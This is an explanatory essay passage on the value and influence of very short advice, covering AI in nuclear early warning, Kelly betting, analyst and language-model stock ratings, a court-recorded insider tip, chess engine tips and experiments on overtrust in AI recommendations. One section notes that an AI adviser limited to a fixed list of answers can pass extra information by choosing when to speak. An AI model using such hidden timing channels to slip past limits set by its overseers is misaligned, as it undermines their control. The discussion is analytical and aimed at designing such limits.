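Some analysts dispute that the procedure forces the president to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that a president can always wait for better information, and that officials today would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching while under attack, because enough American forces would survive to retaliate later.

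To measure the effect of the recommendation, researchers would have to give it to some decision-makers and withhold it from others in the same situation. They can do this with people playing games, but not with presidents under attack.

### AI in warning and planning

American policy reserves the launch decision for humans rather than AI, according to Dumbacher, who worked on this commitment in government. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that the president should remain the only person who can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he has since said, as head of Strategic Command, that the armed forces should adopt AI in a way that "preserves human judgment".

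These positions leave room for AI in the earlier steps. Dumbacher expects it mainly in nuclear planning, in combining intelligence data and in early warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, an interview from June 2026, Scharre and Depp say that this is not a priority for now and that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for general planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

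*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to develop technology that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. People still interpret the warnings. Agahi, writing for an arms control group, thinks AI could help them recognise false alarms and faulty sensors, but worries that it may not account for the political situation and that officers may rely on it too much.

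A human could make the final decision, as the policy requires, and still depend on an AI's answer. Suppose an AI took over the warning teams' assessment and could reply only "no", "medium" or "high". Each answer is sometimes the right one, so, as with the floodgates, people couldn't make this low-bandwidth oracle safe by removing an answer.

A warning that gives more detail than a confidence level might be safer. In October 1960, according to an account RTVI relays, a radar station in Greenland warned with 99.9% certainty of a Soviet missile attack. Its signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway, and the station corrected the error before anyone informed the president. An officer who saw only "high" could not have discovered the error, but one who also saw the position and distance of the supposed missiles might have.

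## The evidence of investment calls

Investors act on short recommendations every day, and researchers can check afterwards how each stock performed. No such record exists for launch recommendations, because no president has had to act on one during a real attack. "Buy" and "sell" work as selection messages because the investor already has the money, the brokerage account and the list of shares. Investment theory also gives a direct conversion from bits to growth of wealth.

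### A gambler with a private wire

The theory comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), published in the same Bell journal as Shannon's paper eight years later. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games while bookmakers still offer the original odds. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money, so each result is worth one bit. If the wire has no errors, the gambler should bet everything every time. Each result doubles the money, so after N games the gambler has 2^N times the original stake. With one game a week, this is like an investment that pays 100% interest a week.

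If the wire is right only 60% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average, multiplying the money by 1.2 per game. But with a single wrong tip, the bettor loses everything, and the chance of having any money left after ten games is 0.6%. The average is high only because the rare bettor who wins all ten has 1,024 times the original stake.

Kelly therefore looked for the bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. With a tip that is right with probability q, the long-run growth per bet, measured in doublings, is

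G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f).

This is highest when f = 2q − 1, and the growth rate is then

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The 1 is the gambler's uncertainty about an even bet before the tip arrives, and the other terms subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a tip that is right 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of the gambler's money. About 0.971 bits of uncertainty remain, so G is 0.029 bits, or growth of about 2% per bet. Over ten bets with six wins and four losses, the money grows by a factor of 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22, which matches that rate. A gambler who stakes 40% on the same tip loses about 0.2% per bet.

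The argument extends to bets with many outcomes. At fair odds, $1 on an outcome with probability p(x) pays 1/p(x) dollars. Suppose the gambler hears message m and spreads all the money over the outcomes, with a share b(x) on each. If x happens, the gambler has b(x)/p(x) times as much as before. The average logarithm of this is highest when the shares equal the revised probabilities p(x | m), which gives

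G = Σₘ p(m) Σₓ p(x | m) log₂ [p(x | m) / p(x)].

At fair odds, the best possible long-run growth rate, G, equals Shannon's measure of the information the tip carries about the outcome. Without a tip, the best possible growth rate is zero, so all of G comes from the tip. A k-bit message can't carry more than k bits of information, so it can't make wealth grow by more than a factor of 2^k per bet in the long run.

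In a race between eight equally good horses, one bit can tell the gambler which half of the field contains the winner. The gambler spreads the money over those four horses and doubles it every time. The sender could instead use the bit to say whether horse 1 will win. The money then grows eightfold one time in eight and by a seventh otherwise, equivalent to steady growth of 46% per race. The two messages were equally good for choosing among eight plans, but the even split is better for a gambler who reinvests, because it resolves one bit of uncertainty instead of 0.54. The limit applies to long-run growth, and a single one-bit message can still multiply the gambler's money by eight.

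Suppose two funds, one with $1,000 and one with $1 billion, receive the same tips. A perfect tip on an even bet earns the small fund $1,000 and the large fund $1 billion. The growth from the 60% tip is about $20 for the small fund and $20 million for the large one. Restricting an adviser's bits therefore caps the percentage by which wealth can grow, as supporters of the restriction say, but their critics are right that it doesn't cap the sum of money, which depends on how much the receiver can stake.

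The value of a tip also depends on compounding. Kelly mentions a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week without reinvesting his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each time, and the 60% tip earns him an average of 20 cents a week, however long he plays.

Kelly also gives formulas for a racetrack that keeps part of the money. If the track keeps a tenth of each win, the best stake on the 60% tip falls to about 16%, and growth falls from 2% to about 1.1% per bet. A tip that is right 52% of the time becomes worthless, because the gambler must win 52.6% of the bets to break even.

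### What investors would pay for a bit

Few investors care only about long-run growth. In *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2013) asked whether entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, also ranks information correctly for people with other attitudes to risk. In their ranking, one source of information beats another if somebody would pay more for it than anybody would pay for the other. They prove that this ranks every pair of sources, and that the better source always reduces entropy by more on average.

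The proof by Cabrales and colleagues assumes that investors would rather do nothing than take any chance of losing everything, and that they become no more willing to risk a given share of their wealth as they get richer. It also assumes that they can always decline to invest and can't end up in debt.

Before the information arrives, every investment on offer may look unprofitable on average. For example, an asset might lose 7 in one of three equally likely situations and gain 2 or 3 in the other two. It loses money on average, but an investor who learns that the bad situation won't occur would buy it.

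The investors also start with the same probabilities. An investor who is almost sure the dollar is about to collapse will value financial news from China differently from one who isn't. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no ranking of this kind can hold for every starting belief.

An investor who values every doubling of wealth equally, as Kelly's gambler does, would pay the most for information. If every investment the theorem allows is available, this investor would give up at most a share 1 − 2^−I of their wealth for I bits. A perfect bit is therefore worth up to half of what the investor owns, or $500 to the small fund and $500 million to the large one. The 60% tip is worth up to about 2% of the investor's wealth.

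The ranking compares the highest prices anyone would pay, so a particular investor may still prefer the lower-ranked source. For example, someone who can bet only on baseball would pay nothing for a full bit about a horse race.

### How prices respond to analysts' ratings

Brokerage analysts' stock ratings are very short messages to investors. CFA Institute's *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001), a research digest for investment professionals, describes a sample of about 360,000 ratings from 1986 to 1996, in which more than 4,300 analysts rated stocks from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). Five labels can carry at most 2.3 bits. These carried less because most were favourable. The average rating moved from 2.37 to 2.04 over the period, while an even spread would average 3.

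In *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, Womack (1996) examined new buy and sell recommendations from major American brokerage firms. Prices moved sharply when the recommendations came out, although few of them coincided with public news or contained new facts. Prices then drifted further in the same direction. The drift averaged 2.4% and soon ended after buy recommendations, but averaged −9.1% and lasted six months after sell recommendations. One possible reason for the difference is that analysts seldom recommended selling, so readers learned more from a sell recommendation than from a buy.

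An investor who read the recommendation after the price first jumped could profit only from the drift that followed. The jump is hard to interpret because investors may have trusted the analyst's judgement, or their buying may have made the recommendation come true, as can happen when an AI publishes a stock pick.

The meaning of a rating also depends on what the analyst said before. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2010), in *Ratings Changes, Levels, and Analysts' Recommendations*, looked at stocks that had moved up by one level. Those that reached "buy" or "strong buy" then beat expectations by 2 basis points (0.02%) a day, which would come to about 5% over a year if it continued. Stocks that moved up only to "hold" or "sell" gained an insignificant 0.1 basis points a day.

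A study summarised by CFA Institute (2016) used more recent data, on rating changes from 2003 to 2010, and found that the average drift after a change no longer differed persistently from zero. It concludes that investors did not underreact to the changes and that analysts were not demonstrably better informed about a stock's prospects. Trading had become cheaper, so professional traders may have removed the drift by acting on it.

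The older results show what an investor could have earned by following a fixed rule. *Vice or Advice* (2008) examines whether people actually profited, and points out that real investors may buy and sell at different times from those the standard calculations assume.

### Ratings from language models

Researchers now get similar ratings from language models. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had GPT-4 score news headlines published after its training data ended. In the October 2025 version of the paper, portfolios based on these scores matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but that reaction was over too quickly for anyone to trade on. The scores also predicted some of the later drift, mainly for small companies and bad news.

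*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) uses an even cruder signal. ChatGPT labels *Wall Street Journal* news as good, bad or neutral for the market as a whole, and it labelled more than half of the news neutral. An investor who followed the good-news signal would have gained the equivalent of a guaranteed 3.55% return after trading costs. However, a model's training data may include what happened after old news, which would inflate the results of a test on past data.

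Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, avoided this problem by collecting ratings before the market opened each day. From April 2025 to January 2026, a model searched the web and rated every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, from −5 to +5. A portfolio of the 20 top-rated stocks gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. Naming 20 stocks out of 1,000 takes about 138 bits, roughly the information in a 140-character sentence. The lowest-rated stocks did not do measurably worse than expected.

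It is less clear whether these gains exceed trading costs. Chen and Pu report a daily *alpha* (the return left after allowing for general market movements and common investment styles) of 0.184% in their text but 0.334% in their tables, and they call the draft preliminary. The only trading cost they count is the gap between buying and selling prices, which is less than a tenth of the lower figure.

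But the portfolio replaced 57% of its stocks every day. If the holdings were equal in size, the lower alpha would disappear once each purchase or sale cost about 16 basis points. Large orders could easily cost that much.

In a broader test, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade 56 large American stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, with realistic costs. No model earned a statistically significant alpha in 91 runs. The models' decisions beat about 54% of random choices from the same day and industry, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

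Wang also showed how an error of a few minutes can make a signal look profitable. A simple rule was to buy a stock after a headline about good results and bet against it after bad ones. When the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade. But this allowed trades at the closing price on headlines published after the close. Once the simulation accounted for publication times, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

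These results don't directly contradict those of Chen and Pu, whose model could search the live web and had many more stocks to choose from. But Wang found that two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so nine months of one model's ratings are weak evidence of lasting skill.

Short instructions had a much clearer effect on what the models did. Wang added one rule to a model's prompt, asking it to keep 30% in cash when markets were uncertain or falling, and the share it held in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points. The model didn't need to be good at predicting prices for the rule to have this effect.

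### Half a minute before the close

The effect of one good tip is hard to see in averages over thousands of ratings, but court records describe one such tip in detail. On 23 September 2008, eight days after the bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the board of Goldman Sachs met by telephone to approve a $5 billion investment from Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. Goldman planned to announce it after the stock market closed at 4 p.m. Rajat Gupta, a director, was on the line until about 3:53.

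Then, at about 3:54, Gupta's assistant connected his phone to the direct line of Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the Galleon hedge funds. The call lasted 30 to 35 seconds. These details come from *USA v. Gupta* (2014), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Gupta's conviction for securities fraud and conspiracy.

At about 3:56, Rajaratnam told a trader to buy 100,000 Goldman shares. The trader could get only 67,200 before the close, so Rajaratnam turned to Galleon's co-founder, who bought another 200,000. Together the shares cost more than $33 million. Goldman announced the investment at about 6 p.m., and its share price rose from $125.05 to $133.00 by the end of the next day.

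Reported profits differ because they cover different shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, sued both men, and its *Complaint* puts the profit at more than $800,000 on the 217,200 shares bought for Rajaratnam's own funds. Courthouse News quotes the indictment's figure of about $840,000 for the same shares. The appeals court's figure of more than $1 million also includes 50,000 shares that the co-founder bought for his own portfolio. If those shares earned the same profit per share, the figures are consistent.

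Nobody recorded the call, and the evidence that Gupta passed on the news was circumstantial. But a government wiretap on Rajaratnam's mobile phone recorded him the next morning telling a colleague about a call "saying something good might happen to Goldman". (He said it came at 3:58, but the phone records and the trades show that it came earlier.) If good and bad news had seemed equally likely to him, that message would have carried at most one bit.

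It may have been worth less. The SEC alleged that his funds had bought more than 150,000 Goldman shares on 22 and 23 September, around the time of other calls with Gupta, so he probably already expected good news.

The profit was about 3% of what the shares cost. $1 million is about 0.04% of the more than $2.6 billion that Galleon managed a few months later. Kelly's gambler would have staked everything on a perfect tip, but Rajaratnam had about four minutes and couldn't find enough shares. The SEC says he tried to buy 350,000.

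An earlier tip shows how much the extra time could be worth. The SEC alleged that Gupta told Rajaratnam in June 2008 that Goldman's quarterly results were good, though this was not among the counts on which the jury convicted Gupta. Rajaratnam had nearly a week before the announcement. His funds bought 350,000 shares over two days, and options that would pay off if the price rose, and made more than $18 million. The message was about as simple as "something good might happen", but the gain was roughly 20 times as large.

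The tip could also have been worth more to another Galleon trader, who had bet $170 million on financial stocks falling. Every 1% rise in those stocks would have cost him $1.7 million. He could have acted on the same few words, but they never reached him, and he complained bitterly that evening that nobody had warned him.

### What keeps the profit down

In Kelly's model, a fund a million times larger earns a million times more from the same tip. This doesn't hold in real markets, because a large order pushes up the price the buyer pays. Kelly noted that extra betting lowers the odds, and thought the same probably happened in stock market speculation.

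Wang's simulation estimates this effect with a common formula that multiplies the stock's typical daily price movement by the square root of the order's share of daily trading. Suppose a stock typically moves 2% a day, investors trade $400 million of it daily, and a tip correctly predicts a rise of 1%. Excluding the cost of selling, the profit depends on the order's size as follows.

| Size of order | Extra price paid | Profit |
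|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.10% | $9,000 |
| $10 million | 0.32% | $68,000 |
| $44 million | 0.66% | $148,000 |
| $100 million | 1.00% | nothing |

The most anyone can make from this tip is about $148,000. A fund with $1 billion can't make more from it than one with $44 million, and if it put $100 million into the stock it would make nothing. The formula is only a rough guide for orders this large, and Wang capped orders at 1% of daily trading. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) similarly says that academic tests of trading signals need to include realistic costs and limits on position size, especially for smaller companies.

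A tip also loses its value when other people have it. If every gambler knows that a team has a 60% chance of winning, the odds will adjust until a bet on that team earns nothing on average. Lopez-Lira and Tang find that returns from their strategy fall as more investors use language models. Similarly, the drift after analysts' ratings seems to have disappeared.

Language models may also copy the same experts. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models read analysts' reports and gave their own ratings. They agreed with the analysts considerably more often when the reports included the analysts' ratings. An investor who consults several models may therefore get the same opinion several times.

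The receiver also has to judge how reliable the source is. Suppose a gambler believes that tips on even-money bets are right 60% of the time, and so stakes 20% of his money on each. If the tips are really no better than a coin toss, he loses about 2% per bet over a long run of bets, as much as he would have gained had he been right about them. If the tips are always right, he gains 20% per bet when he could have gained 100% by staking everything.

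Some doubt about investment calls from language models seems justified. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, found that stock recommendations from four models contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information. With close human supervision, which takes far more effort than reading the word "buy", the models could beat the market.

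Rajaratnam had decided whom to trust before the phone rang. His assistant had instructions to put through calls from only five people near the end of the trading day, and the Second Circuit records that Gupta was one of them.

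## Experiments on short strategic advice

Phone records and trades show what Rajaratnam did after a half-minute call, but nobody can rerun that afternoon without the call. In experiments, researchers can repeat a game many times, or show people a recommendation and count how many change their minds.

### A few tips from a stronger player

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a chess player gains by cheating a few times in a game. Cheats often use only a few computer moves because a long run of excellent moves looks suspicious.

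Keren had the chess program Stockfish play both sides at a rating of 1500, the level of a player past the beginner stage. Another copy, rated 3190, which is stronger than the world champion, monitored the game. It could suggest a move to White a limited number of times, and White always played the suggested move.

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Without help, White averaged about 0.51, above half because moving first is a small advantage. Each average covers a million games and has a standard error below 0.001. The weak program picks its moves partly at random, so games rarely repeated. In a test of 100,000 games, almost every one had reached a different position by White's tenth move.

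In the simplest version, the helper gave its tips at random moments. Keren then tried a *gain threshold*. Before each of White's moves, the helper estimated White's expected score after the kind of move White usually finds and after the kind the helper would choose. It gave a tip as soon as the difference reached a fixed threshold. With one tip, the best threshold was 0.205, about a fifth of a win. With two, it was 0.141 for the first tip and 0.199 for the second, since the helper could use the first tip on a smaller gain and still have one left.

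The threshold's weakness is that a gain of 0.21 now may not be worth taking if a larger one is likely later. Keren's *look-ahead rule* therefore compares the gain from a tip now with the best gain the helper can expect by waiting, estimated from 100,000 stored games. The rule measures both gains by their effect on the final result, allowing for White's return to weak play after the tip.

| Tips allowed | Random moments | Gain threshold | Look-ahead rule |
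|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

One tip at a random moment adds almost nothing to White's score. Keren gives the unaided score as 0.51 in one place and 0.515 in another, so it is hard to say whether the tip helped at all. Oddly, each of the next four random tips added between 0.015 and 0.021, but all five together still helped White less than a single tip under either timing rule.

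Timing the tips well takes a lot of computation. Finding the best thresholds for three tips took a 32-core server more than a month. Keren then built a faster simulation that gave nearly the same result.

### Why the moment matters

Keren doesn't count the bits in a tip, but we can estimate them roughly. Suppose White has 30 legal moves at every turn, the game lasts 40 turns, and the helper is equally likely to pick any move and any turn. Naming the move takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, and choosing the turn takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. One tip therefore carries about 10.2 bits, slightly more than the 10 bits the ministry needed to name one of its 1,024 plans.

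The true figure is probably lower, because none of Keren's timing rules used a tip in the first five moves, and a strong move is often one of only a few sensible candidates.

Dictating all 40 moves would take about 196 bits. A single tip under the look-ahead rule uses roughly 5% of that and closes about 40% of the gap between White's usual score and a certain win.

Five tips at random moments, each naming a strong move, take about 25 bits in total and bring White to 0.585. One well-timed tip takes about ten bits and brings White to 0.705. The same strong program chooses the moves in both cases, so the difference must come from the timing. In most positions, presumably, White's own move is nearly as good as the helper's, or the improvement is small enough for White to lose it later. A few turns decide the game, and a helper that gives tips at random usually misses them.

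Even with the look-ahead rule, the helper sometimes gives the tip too early. Keren split some games in two at the moment of the tip. White took the tip in one branch, and the helper waited for the next good opportunity in the other. Counting only the better of the two results raised the average from 0.705 to 0.743. Part of that gain must be luck, though, because the better of two uncertain results is usually higher than either one on average.

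The timing doesn't help the weak program without the move. If the helper said only "now", White would play the move it was going to play anyway. The timing and the move work together, like the list of plans and the number that picks one.

A good human player might get more out of a bare signal. At Las Palmas in 1996, Garry Kasparov agonised over his 20th move against Viswanathan Anand. According to ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*, he wanted to push a pawn but couldn't make it work in his calculations, and the game ended in a draw. His helpers told him straight afterwards that the push would have won. He already had the move in mind, so a single bit would have been enough to tell him it worked.

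### What silence tells the receiver

About half of the 10.2 bits are in the timing, so White could also learn from the turns on which the helper says nothing. If the tip is equally likely to come on any of 40 turns, 20 silent turns rule out half the possibilities, which gives White one bit of information.

Under the gain threshold, White can also infer from silence that the helper expects to gain less than about a fifth of a win by choosing White's move. A human who knew the rule could then play a natural move and save time on the clock, but Stockfish made no use of this. After the last tip, White learns nothing from silence, because the helper has to stay silent.

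This is a problem for anyone who tries to restrict an adviser by counting only what it says. A list of 30 permitted moves allows 4.9 bits, but an adviser that also chooses when to speak has about twice as many. Computer scientists who study algorithms with advice avoid this by making the oracle send a fixed number of bits. The owners of an AI adviser could similarly demand an answer at set times and put "nothing to report" on the list, so that the count at least includes silence. They could also choose when to ask, but they would then have to recognise the turns that matter, and Keren's random tips show that the adviser's strength adds little for someone who can't.

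### From engines to people

Keren's scores are probably too high for human cheats. White's helper was rated 1,690 points above White, and a player whose helper was closer to their own strength would presumably gain less. People are also worse than programs at winning from a good position. Keren compared the programs with people of about the same rating on the website Lichess. From positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the program averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. Across the positions he compared, the humans scored about 0.08 less, so he estimates that a human with one well-timed tip would score 0.63 instead of 0.71. He leaves tests on human players to future work.

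That estimate still assumes that the player follows the tip. Stockfish had to follow it, but a person may distrust the helper or prefer another move.

### A label and a missile

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow an AI in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight aerial images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

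The robot randomly agreed with the participant half the time, whatever the image had shown. Its message, "enemy" or "civilian", was one bit long and carried no information about the target.

The first experiment had 135 participants. They changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and 61.9% of their decisions about the missile went against their first answer. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the figures were 67.3% and 66.7%. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their minds.

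Following the robot's advice made participants less accurate. In the first experiment, they were right 72.1% of the time before they heard from the robot, but 53.8% of the time after it disagreed with them. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. They could have ignored the advice, but they didn't know it was random, and nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

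In the second experiment, some participants dealt with a humanoid robot that talked, gestured and reacted to their choices. Others saw a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box and was otherwise silent during the task. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications with the humanoid and 65.1% with the plain machine, so nearly all of the effect came from the verdict itself.

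Given what the participants believed, changing their minds was fairly reasonable. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 56 out of 100, and they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who kept their first answers had been more confident in them (67 on average) than those who switched (50). Their mistake was to think the robot's advice was informed, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

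The participants were not soldiers, and no lives depended on their decisions. Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real military targeting, and they want it repeated with people who have relevant training.

### Cadets who refused

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had already worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. At the end of the course, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five options, so specifying a choice takes about 2.3 bits. The options ranged from saving all the civilians and losing all the soldiers, with six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers and losing all the civilians, with four million deaths.

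The cadets first chose on their own. They then received a written recommendation to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and chose again. Thirty of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer. The share was about the same for those advised by the robot (20 of 41) and those advised by the human (10 of 21).

Many of those who refused wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't, and that a lower death toll didn't make it right to kill innocent people. Some compromised on an option with fewer deaths that still spared some civilians. Several also said they didn't trust a computer's morals, but cadets with a human adviser resisted about as often.

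The same adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their first choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one did, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less.

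The advice seems to have worked best when it pushed cadets in a direction they already favoured. It is hard to be sure how much of the change in their answers the advice caused, because every cadet received both recommendations in the same order. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered the question three times without advice, and some people may change their answer just because someone asks again.

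### Going part of the way

Those cadets could compromise because their options lay on a scale. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of partial obedience with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each employee divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could then revise the division. A cash bonus depended on how the portfolio performed.

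Half of the employees saw a risky portfolio and half a cautious one, both generated by AI models in spring 2024. The average portfolios of the two groups differed about 37% as much as the recommendations did. If everyone had copied the advice, the figure would have been 100%. About 81% of participants changed something after seeing the advice. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average.

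Choi and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short paragraph explaining the recommendation, and the other half only the numbers. Stating a division among 11 products in whole percentages takes at most about 45 bits. The paragraph added hundreds more but had no detectable effect on how closely people followed the advice.

People had the most influence over the outcome here because they could compromise between their own view and the adviser's. Someone deciding whether to fire a missile has no middle option. When options are separate like this, a recommendation that only partly persuades someone may still change the whole decision.

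### Wrong labels in medicine

Doctors have training that Holbrook's participants lacked, and they still follow wrong labels. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

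When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but a one-word category still misled the most experienced readers more than a third of the time.

Figures like these can overstate an adviser's influence, because people sometimes make the same mistake without the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares consultations in which physicians saw an AI's suggested diagnosis on screen with consultations in which the suggestion was hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of cases if they could see it and 40.4% if they couldn't. Much of the apparent obedience was therefore error that physicians would have made anyway, and the difference between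 the groups was not statistically significant.

Doctors also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners checking images of the gullet for disease disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct answer that matched the AI's suggestion.

Attitudes to advice vary a good deal between professions and tasks. Clinicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgment and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

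### Advice that comes less often

Advisers may get more attention if they speak less. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break their release terms. Each participant judged 50 defendants on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. An algorithm's estimate on that scale takes about 3.5 bits to send.

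Some participants always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own. Others saw it only when a second program, trained on earlier participants' guesses, predicted that it would improve theirs. The program predicted this in 37% of cases. People accepted the advice about 31% of the time when it always appeared and about 74% of the time when it appeared selectively.

Rarity seems to explain most of the difference, because acceptance was also 68% when the advice appeared at random moments. But accuracy depended on the timing, as it did in chess. Noti and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus its error. People averaged 0.560 without advice, 0.578 with either constant or randomly timed advice, and 0.622 with well-timed advice. On a second score, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the gap between well-timed and constant advice was smaller (0.781 to 0.770).

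An AI's silence doesn't affect everyone in the same way. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions, each with four or five options. One group always received advice from the AI. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle questions it answered "No advice available." The researchers picked those two questions at random, so the silence carried no information about them, though participants had reason to think it did.

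On the last two questions, the AI gave every participant a recommendation that differed from their first choice. Among people who rated their financial skill highly, 38.2% switched to its recommendation if it had never stayed silent, compared with 53.3% if it sometimes had. Among the rest, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent, which may be why they were more willing to listen later. The AI that always advised may also have put off the experts in the other group. On two of the middle questions, it told participants to pick a different good option even if they had already picked one, and this second-guessing could make a confident person stop listening.

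### Reasons, messengers and time

Explanations had mixed results. They had no measurable effect on the Korean pension savers. But in *The explanation makes sense* (2026), where people sorted news articles with help from a language model, the odds of changing a decision were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. That result rests on only 51 changed decisions, and the model's label also differed between the two groups for some articles.

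More detail can also make advice less helpful. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays generally became less accurate when they saw a heat map of the AI's findings. Their accuracy rose again when they saw a yes-or-no diagnosis with the AI's confidence as a percentage.

People who take longer over their first answer seem more likely to keep it. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) switched in 42.9% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, and the likelihood of switching fell by 18% with each doubling of the time they spent on their first decision. They may have spent longer on questions they cared about or understood, so this doesn't prove that forcing people to think longer would make them switch less. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing a compulsory pause before the AI gives its view.

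A human messenger can make an AI's advice more persuasive. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice that came directly from an AI with advice that passed through a banker. According to a summary by HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved because they felt more comfortable with their decisions. Putting a person between an AI and a decision-maker could therefore increase the AI's influence, if that person usually passes its advice on.

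Longer contact with an adviser doesn't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), most of the 572 participants decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the organisers would carry out the decisions of lottery winners. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant acting as an adviser, and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. People who see a picture for less than a second have good reason to think that a machine saw it better, but a machine has no similar advantage in judging how much money they want to keep.
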